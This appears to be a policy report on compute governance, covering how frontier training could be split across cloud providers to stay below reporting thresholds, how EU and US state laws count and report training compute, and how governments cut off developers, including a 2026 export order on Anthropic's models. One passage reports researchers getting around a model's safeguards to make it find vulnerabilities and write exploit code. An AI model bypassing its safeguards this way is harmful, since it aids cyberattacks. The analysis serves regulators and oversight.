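A single provider can fairly easily notice a customer dividing a run among its data centres, because it has all the records. Several providers would have to combine their data to notice a run divided among them. Heim and colleagues nevertheless thought in 2024 that splitting a frontier run to stay below a regulatory threshold would be very difficult. A regulator could set the threshold slightly above the computation used for current models, and the next generation would usually need about ten times as much. A developer would therefore need more than ten providers to keep every share below the threshold, and few companies could supply that much computing power.

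The number of providers needed to keep each share below the threshold depends on how far the whole model exceeds it, so the argument holds only if computation grows slightly more than tenfold. If the threshold is 20% above what current models used and the next model uses ten times as much as they did, nine providers are enough. The table gives the smallest number of providers that keeps every share below 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that splitting wastes no computation.

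| Model's total computation | Providers needed | H100s at each over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 29,000 |
| 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 | 28,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 | 32,000 |
| 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 | 35,000 |
| 25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 26 | 37,000 |

The largest models no longer fall just below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest training runs over the internet at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4. That suggests Grok 4 used around 10²⁶ FLOP or a few times more. The ten-provider argument is now stronger for the largest models, because a developer would need 26 providers to keep each one's share of a 25 × 10²⁶ FLOP run below the threshold. But the threshold is supposed to cover every model above it, and a developer only slightly over it needs two providers.

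The assumption of tenfold jumps also looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training computation has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes around 17 months. A lab that followed this trend and trained a larger model every six months would use about 2.2 times as much computation each time. If the threshold were just above the computation used for its previous model, the lab could split the next one among three providers and keep each provider's share below the threshold.

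It is harder to say how many companies could host a share of a training run, but the number may well be above ten. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts described earlier already involve eight suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. Some of that capacity doesn't exist yet. But a company can host one share without being able to host the entire run. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s and that the largest data centres held about 300,000 each. A share of 32,000 is about a tenth of one such site.

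The ten-provider argument is therefore weak for models slightly above the threshold. The number of chips at each provider is a better reason to expect detection, because it stays near 30,000 in every row of the table. Warnings below the threshold would also help, since each provider in the six-way split would exceed even Egan and Heim's 80% warning level.

To detect structuring, someone has to notice that six large customers are really one. Seferis and Fist conclude that this is probably feasible if cloud companies verify their customers and share records with each other or a regulator, though they acknowledge that the sharing is "only partially implemented". They propose a detailed detection method but didn't test it on records from real providers. Kryś and colleagues are more pessimistic about progress so far, saying that customer checks and workload monitoring aren't developing fast enough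 to deal with the risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict Seferis and Fist, who assess what governments and providers could build rather than what they have built.

### How well does training across distant sites work?

Six providers can work on one run at the same time only if the training method works over slow links between them. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion weights) over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years if the machines exchanged data after every step.

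Low-communication methods reduce how often sites exchange data. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site starts with a full copy of the model and trains alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then exchange their accumulated changes, combine them into a new version of the model, and start again. Researchers have also shrunk each exchange by sending less precise numbers or only the most important changes.

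Smaller, less frequent exchanges greatly reduce the bandwidth needed. If each step of the earlier trillion-weight model lasts 10 seconds, sending two bytes per weight after every step requires a link of about 1.6 terabits per second. Sending half a byte per weight every 500 steps lowers the average to 0.8 gigabits per second. Each exchange would still contain half a terabyte, and it would happen about every 83 minutes. A provider could notice that, but only the other provider's records would show what happened at the far end.

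DiLoCo also makes training less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If this inefficiency grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, the six-way example would need about 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce the same model. Each provider would then host about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer would need eight providers to bring every share below it.

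A newer version may lose less. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional training would have over such links. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. It also lets a site keep training when another fails, and it can combine two generations of Google's chips in one run.

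This is good evidence that distant data centres can train a small model together with little loss, but weaker evidence that they could do the same with a frontier model, which may have around 100 times as many weights. Google also owned all the sites, chips and software in the test. A run across two companies' clouds might have to combine chips from different makers, and engineers at each company would see only the part of any fault that occurred in their own systems.

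Other public runs are larger in some respects, but most are far from the frontier:

| Run | Size | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion weights; 6 × 10²² FLOP | Contributors on several continents | Similar to a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with about as much computation (Epoch AI) |
| INTELLECT-2, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion weights | More than 800 machines | Seemed to do worse than the model it started from; cause unclear (Kryś and colleagues) |
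| Covenant-72B | 72 billion weights | Contributors over the internet | Still training in December 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Google's test | 12 billion weights | Four US regions | Completed (Douillard) |
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 | Not public | Several data centres each | Released as products; distances not public (Kryś and colleagues) |

INTELLECT-1 performed poorly for a model with its number of weights but reasonably well for the computation used to train it. Its contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates, so a better schedule could have saved some of that time.

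The rapid progress worries some people who want to regulate AI through computing power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers might train frontier models on scattered hardware instead of in large, detectable clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that governments could become unable to detect frontier runs within a decade if the trend continues. It also discusses the critic Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. He thinks governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic.

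Mueller's objection would be strongest if frontier developers could use thousands of small, scattered machines. Epoch AI considers this technically feasible but doubts that anyone can gather enough machines. The largest active network it found ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, some 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. It would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. Kryś and colleagues also point out that these methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing the amount they need. Somebody would therefore still receive large bills for a frontier run on rented machines.

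### Has anyone trained one model on two companies' clouds?

Researchers have split training among cloud providers on a small scale. *How Can We Train Deep Learning Models Across Clouds and Continents?* (Erben, Mayer and Jacobsen, 2023) measured the cost and speed of training image, language and speech models across zones, continents and cloud providers. The experiments used spot machines, which providers rent out cheaply and can take back at short notice. In a larger training run, INTELLECT-1, several parties contributed hardware.

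Kryś and colleagues, writing in mid-2025, don't name any frontier training run that used two companies' clouds. Labs seldom publish where they train, so one could have taken place without becoming public. The multi-site runs the paper describes for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 show that labs can combine data centres, but not that they have combined providers.

A lab that needs more power than one site can supply has easier options than splitting a run among providers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. If one company ran all twelve sites, it would still have records of the whole run.

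Giving each provider a different job is much easier than any of this. The lab only has to copy a model or some finished text from one provider to another, and labs' existing contracts would let them do it. Governments are therefore more likely to see the three-provider case than the six-way split, and in the three-provider case the lab's own report is the quickest way to learn the total.

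## Who must report the computing power under current law?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training computation to decide which AI developers to regulate. Each places the duty on the developer and counts the computation for the whole model, wherever the developer trained it. Only the EU requires the developer to report the total. None of the four requires cloud providers to report what their customers train, and no general federal rule in the United States appears to require it either.

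| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Does the total combine providers and stages? | Cloud provider's duty over customers' training | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer, with an estimate of the total | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or expected | Yes, including synthetic data | None | European Commission, mainly through the developer |
| California, SB 53 | Developer, but not the total | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes for training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; synthetic data unclear | None | Attorney general, in an investigation |
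| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | None | State office, attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | None | State agency, attorney general; outside auditor from 2028 |
| US federal rules | Nobody, under any general rule | None in force; 10²⁶ FLOP in the revoked order | No rule | None in general; export controls may apply to foreign customers | No one with a standing role |

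### What the EU asks for

In the AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. A duty on providers therefore applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, but not to a company that only rents them chips.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The notice must include the estimated computation and the method used to estimate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

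The duty often arises before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* points out that developers allocate computing power for large runs in advance, so they can usually predict that a model will exceed the threshold. Suppose a lab spends 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pre-training at a steady rate over 90 days. It passes the EU threshold on the third day and the American states' threshold on the thirtieth, but it would have known that it would pass both when it signed the rental contract.

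Under recital 111 of the Act, the total includes computation for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Moving any of this work to another cloud doesn't remove it from the total. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts the developer's later work on it as part of the same model. A lab therefore can't reset the count by doing its reinforcement learning elsewhere and calling the result a new model.

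Developers of general-purpose models, including smaller ones, generally have to keep technical documentation that includes the computation used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft treated 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose and that the final version raised this to 10²³.

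The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model and impose fines. These powers let it question a suspicious estimate, but the first answers would come from the company that made the estimate.

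### What the American states ask for

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a "frontier model" using more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of who owns the machines. According to the law's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

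A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks of using its models internally. None of these documents has to include the total computing power used in training, so a company can comply fully without telling California whether its model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 50 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

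New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same definition and requires nearly the same transparency report. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the statement to include the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts.

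Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the counting rule and requires a similar disclosure statement, renewed every year instead of every two.

New York might be able to get the figure without another law. Its new office decides what else the disclosure statement must contain, and can consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could plausibly ask for the training total and a list of the providers involved. Illinois's agency can also set the contents of its form, but the act doesn't give it the same express power to add other reports. A false answer on either form would carry a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million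 in revenue. Larger penalties might apply if a court treated the form as a document that didn't comply with the act.

These larger penalties apply only to large developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the California and New York amounts. A smaller company that crossed 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty sections wouldn't apply if it didn't.

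Such a company is plausible. By the earlier estimate, training a model at the threshold takes 60,000 H100s running for 57 days, or about 82 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $164 million, which a well-funded start-up with almost no revenue could pay.

### The cloud provider's position

Companies that only host or use other companies' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California and Illinois definitions have the same effect. Google may have duties for Gemini, and SpaceXAI for Grok, but renting chips to Anthropic does not give either company duties for Claude.

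An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of especially advanced systems to assess those systems' risks, according to a California State Assembly committee summary. Its final text also covered companies operating large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirements for operators.

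The lost duty might not have solved the problem of customers splitting their work among cloud providers, because it depended on how much computing power a customer used at one operator's cluster. But operators would at least have had to keep records that investigators could later put together.

The new laws' incident-reporting rules don't apply to the host either. The developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a cloud provider discovers a theft that has caused no such harm, none of the three acts requires it to tell the state, though its contract or another law may require it to tell someone.

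### Which operations count?

Two engineers can correctly measure the computing power used in the same training run and get different totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that ambiguities like this create loopholes in laws with computing thresholds, and proposes seven principles for closing them.

Synthetic data is the hardest case under the American state laws. Their definitions list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not generating synthetic data. The total "shall include" the listed stages, which doesn't necessarily exclude others, so a regulator could argue that generating the data was part of training the model. A developer could reply that the legislature could have listed it, as the EU did.

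The two kinds of work can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model writes a million answers to mathematics problems, a program marks them, and the lab trains on the correct ones. The computation used to write the answers should count if the lab calls this reinforcement learning, but it might not if the lab saves the correct answers and calls them a synthetic dataset. Generating the answers at a separate cloud provider's site could make the synthetic dataset label look more natural, because no training would happen there.

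Another dispute is whether repeated arithmetic should count. Training software often throws away intermediate results to save memory and computes them again when it needs them. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier labs, argues that these recomputations shouldn't count because they don't make the model more capable. It also recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model.

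This can matter a lot near the threshold. In the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, two of the six operations go into the prediction. If the software repeats the whole prediction step, the chips perform about 8 × *N* × *D*, a third more. A model that took 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the Forum's method would then have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ on the hardware. The customer would be above the American threshold by the cloud provider's chip counters but below it by the developer's figure. The state laws refer to a quantity of computing power and don't settle which figure is right.

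The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers both hardware-based and weight-based estimates and calls for standard methods. A regulator that received one figure of each type might not be able to tell whether a discrepancy came from the different methods or from a false report.

The state totals also include later modifications, so a model released after 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 0.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning six months later. If the reinforcement learning runs on another provider's cloud, neither provider sees a total above the threshold.

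### When two developers share the work

Splitting a model's training between cloud providers doesn't change how much computing power the law counts toward it, but splitting the training between developers might. Suppose Company A uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train a model and gives it to Company B, which uses another 0.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning. Adding the two stages gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for the model to count as a frontier model in all three states.

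It is less clear who the frontier developer is. California's definition depends partly on how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company has used 10²⁶ operations alone. If each company counts only its own use, the model would have no responsible developer. But the definition also refers to a counting rule that includes the original training run, so it could be read as assigning the whole total to B.

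New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a joint venture or a group acting in concert, so two related companies that planned together to divide the computation between them could count as one. California's SB 53 has no such definition. It combines affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer is large, but doesn't expressly combine their computation.

In the EU, A would have to notify the Commission because its share alone is nine times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. B used about 22% as much, so it would not meet that test.

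### Washington's unfinished rules

The federal government has tried to get reports from developers and from the companies that rent them machines. The main attempts were these:

| Date | Measure | What it required or proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Executive Order 13984 | Commerce Department to write rules making cloud companies verify foreign customers | Outside the 2025 revocation below |
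| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports from developers of the largest models and from owners of large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2024 | Commerce proposal on cloud KYC | Identity checks on foreign customers; reports when they train large models that could assist cyberattacks | Not final at the revocation |
| September 2024 | Commerce proposal on models and clusters | Quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on large clusters | Not final at the revocation |
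| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Power for Commerce to apply export controls to remote use of chips | Passed the House; still needed the Senate |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the notification duty in the 2023 order. Developers had to tell the government about planned and current training, the protection of their weights and the results of safety tests. The September 2024 proposal would have turned this into a regular questionnaire. It would have appealed to a government worried about developers splitting their computing among providers, because the developer would have reported the model and the cluster's owner would have reported the machines. However, neither report would necessarily have named the other party.

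The cloud KYC proposal concerned only foreign customers, so Amazon wouldn't have had to report Anthropic's training runs. It would have covered a foreign developer using three American clouds, but each provider would have had to judge from its own part of the work whether the developer was training a large model.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. The cloud proposal also relied on the 2021 order, which Trump had signed in his first term, so the Commerce Department kept a legal basis for identity checks on foreign customers. In May 2025 the department warned that cloud companies might need an export licence if they knew that a customer based in China would use advanced chips to train a model for weapons or military intelligence. The warning gives providers a reason to look into certain customers, but it doesn't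 require them to count the FLOP those customers use.

The Remote Access Security Act takes the same approach. It would extend export controls from buying a controlled chip to renting one abroad, and Commerce could attach conditions to a licence. The Act would have little effect on a domestic lab that divides its training among domestic providers.

Federal action could also remove reporting duties. The White House's National Policy Framework for AI calls on Congress to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development, according to DWT. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode these state laws without passing its own reporting rule, the EU would be the only one of these governments with a threshold still in force.

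### One model, three providers

The table shows how the laws apply to the lab from the earlier three-provider case and to a smaller developer that splits its work the same way. Amounts are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Large lab | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first provider | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, second provider | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic data, third provider | 0.8 | 0.2 |
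| Total in the EU | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Total of the stages named in state law | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| EU result | Must notify, with an estimate | Must notify, with an estimate |
| Result in the three states | Covered, but files no total | Covered only if synthetic data counts |

Every regime covers the large lab, and would still cover it if it spread the work over twenty providers. Whether the smaller developer is covered depends on the synthetic data rule, which would also be true if it had used a single cloud.

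Splitting computing work across cloud providers can still matter legally when the reporting duty falls on the developer. In the EU, the developer reports the total for the whole model to the Commission, but no cloud provider sends a second figure to compare with it. In the American states, the developer calculates the total itself but does not have to report it, and files only what the law requires of developers above the threshold.

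Splitting the work between providers therefore causes the most trouble when someone tries to check a lab's report. The three providers in the example have billing records, which an investigator with the right legal powers could demand. But these laws don't require providers to keep the records for a set time or to mark which model each job was for. The first provider's hardware might also record 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the large lab's pre-training if the software repeated every prediction step. The lab's honest figure of 3.0 × 10²⁶ would then look a quarter too low.

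An investigator would have the same accounting problem with a single provider, but would need to ask only one company. When a developer uses three, the investigator must first find out about the other two, and the most convenient way to do that is to ask the developer under investigation.

### Auditors and employees

Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent check. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to test its compliance with the act's safety and transparency requirements. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

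The audit report doesn't have to include computing totals. But an auditor has to know which models are frontier models to judge whether the developer applied its safety rules to all of them. It could reasonably ask the developer for invoices from every cloud provider and compare them with the developer's list of training runs. That would bring the separate records together, but the auditor would have to rely on the developer for them, because the act gives it no power to demand them from the cloud providers. The developer can also redact trade secrets before the state receives the report, so Illinois might not learn the computing total even if the auditor does.

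This kind of audit can reveal that an acknowledged frontier lab left out a model. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so it won't identify a company that has never admitted crossing the threshold.

Employees could reveal such a company. California and Illinois give special protection to staff who report that a frontier developer has broken the law, but only if they are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who arranges capacity at three clouds probably knows better how much computing power the training used, but may have to rely on general whistleblower law. The special protections also apply to the developer's conduct, so they do little for a cloud provider's employee who notices that a customer's public statements don't match its bill.

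California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify which developers the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

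## Can a government still cut off a developer through its cloud providers?

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines without knowing what they are computing. Gaps in providers' records therefore weaken enforcement less than the other three roles that Heim and colleagues gave providers. The success of enforcement depends much more on whether the customer can continue its work elsewhere.

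### When one order is not enough

If a developer rents all its computing from one company, a government can stop the work with a single order. If the developer rents from three companies, all three have to comply. For example, if they take two, six and 30 hours, the developer's model stays available somewhere for 30 hours.

Cutting off a lab at one provider may only move its work to another. Suppose a lab needs 90 days to train a model on 60 units of computing power at one provider. On day 30, a government orders that provider to stop. The lab takes its latest checkpoint to a second provider, where it has been using 40 units for research. The remaining work takes 90 days there instead of 60, so the order delays the model by a month. If the lab had 60 units at the second provider, it would lose almost no time on this model, though its other research would suffer.

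A lab cut off by one cloud provider can continue on another only if it has a recent checkpoint stored outside the first provider and has made the same preparations it would make for an outage. Becoming more resilient to accidents therefore also makes a lab harder to shut down.

Location and ownership matter too. The entries below are inferences from who controls each kind of site.

| Where the developer's computing runs | Whom a government could order to stop it | How the cut-off could fail |
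|---|---|---|
| One domestic provider | The provider | The provider delays or goes to court |
| Several domestic providers | Each provider | The government overlooks one, and the work moves there |
| A provider in another country | The provider, if it also does business in the first country | The provider refuses, or its own government objects |
| Leased chips in a partner's building | The partner, which controls the power | The partner can't stop one job without stopping everything |
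| The developer's own data centre | The electricity supplier | The site has its own generators |

A government can also order a developer under its jurisdiction to stop, wherever the machines are. Enforcement through cloud providers matters most when the developer refuses to comply or has lost control of its systems.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos went only to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted both.

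Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to impose a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

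The order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company cut off everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Most times given below come from Anthropic and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source |
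| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that it is revoking access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |
| 26 June | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable |

The cloud resellers seem to have followed Anthropic rather than separate government orders. AWS wrote in a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), which offered Fable in its coding assistant Copilot, suspended it "following Anthropic's announcement". Access evidently stopped on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry too, since Anthropic later promised to "re-enable access" on both, but this doesn't show who stopped it.

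Selling through several channels therefore did little to slow this withdrawal, which was complete less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic had turned down an informal request earlier that day, so the case shows how quickly a developer can act when it objects to an order but obeys it. If a developer disobeyed, the government might have to go to each provider separately.

The case also shows that a provider can sometimes cut off a single model, whereas the 2024 view was that it could only cut off a whole account. AWS withdrew two of Anthropic's models from Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, and left the others running. It could do this because Bedrock lists each model by name. A provider that only rents Anthropic a cluster may not know which model is running on it, and would have to stop the whole cluster or rely on Anthropic to identify the right machines.

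### Was it a proper use of the brake?

Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the problem as the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. On this account, officials used the law only after Anthropic had refused their request.

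Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later found in its own tests that eight models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code, though it had an interest in that result. Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but it thought this order lacked such a process. A Commerce official later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

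The legal basis was uncertain as well. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, applies this to AI, where a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but doesn't receive the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. The essay expresses doubt that this possibility makes ordinary access an export.

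Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law, but says they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model over the internet. That may not hold for a model sold on several clouds, because Amazon may serve Claude through Bedrock from its own machines, including some abroad. Copying weights to a foreign data centre looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a question does, so spreading a model across clouds could give the government a firmer legal basis for an order.

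Amazon's several roles complicate the case further, since it invests in Anthropic, rents it chips, sells its models and competes with it. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that some analysts suspected commercial motives, while others thought Amazon was genuinely worried. Whatever its motives, Amazon contributed by testing the finished model. This didn't require billing records or access to the control plane, and any customer with enough skill could have done it.

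### Who knows who the customer is?

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know whether each person using the models was a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. Ordinary know-your-customer checks don't establish this. They can confirm that a customer is an American company, but the company may have foreign employees, possibly including some who work in the United States.

Selling through other companies makes this harder. Anthropic's prospectus says customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit. AWS (2026) offered Fable both through Bedrock, which AWS manages, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates but where AWS handles billing and sign-in. Copilot users have accounts with GitHub, so Anthropic may know the reseller but not the user.

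A barred customer can look for the channel with the weakest checks. If one requires a passport and another only a payment card, the customer will use the second. Uneven checks therefore make it harder to stop a known hacking group or a company under sanctions. They probably weren't the deciding factor in June, because Anthropic said it couldn't verify nationality in real time, and it made no exception for its own website.

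Commerce made compliance much easier on 26 June, when its second letter named approved organisations. These organisations could use Mythos without a licence, and the permission covered their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic then had to check whether an organisation was on the list, instead of checking the nationality of everyone who worked there. A future order written this way could be enforced account by account on every cloud, but it would also exclude harmless customers missing from the list.

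Such an order is still possible. In the letter that lifted the controls, Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic's legal complaint quotes him and is reproduced on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026).

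Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's demand would have made each of them choose between its defence contracts and its business with Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power at once.

The formal order was much narrower. On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a federal procurement law. The Pentagon then ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under these terms, a cloud company couldn't use Claude to fulfil a defence contract, but it could still rent chips to Anthropic and sell Claude to a bank.

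The cloud companies kept doing business with Anthropic, whatever they told the Pentagon in private. Anthropic signed new computing contracts with Google in March and Amazon in April. This didn't violate the narrow order, so it doesn't show that the companies would have defied the broader demand.

Anthropic challenged two designations, which the Pentagon had made under different laws, and the courts disagreed:

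| | Defence procurement statute (section 3252) | Federal supply-chain statute (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Main reasoning | The statute requires an adversary, and the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech | A supplier can pose a risk without bad intent, and Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude |
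| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Restrictions in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The DC Circuit majority worried that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to act as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

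The judges also considered what a developer can do to a model after delivering it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of the model once it was in use. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

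The Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic much as a lab might reduce its dependence on one cloud provider, by moving work to other suppliers. Roytburg reports that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work by mid-June, and that it said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

### Protection from bad orders and good ones

Using several providers can protect a lab from improper government pressure. If one company supplied all of a lab's computing, an official could press it to drop the lab by threatening its government contracts. The company might comply without any formal order that the lab could challenge in court. A lab with other providers could keep operating long enough to find replacement capacity or sue.

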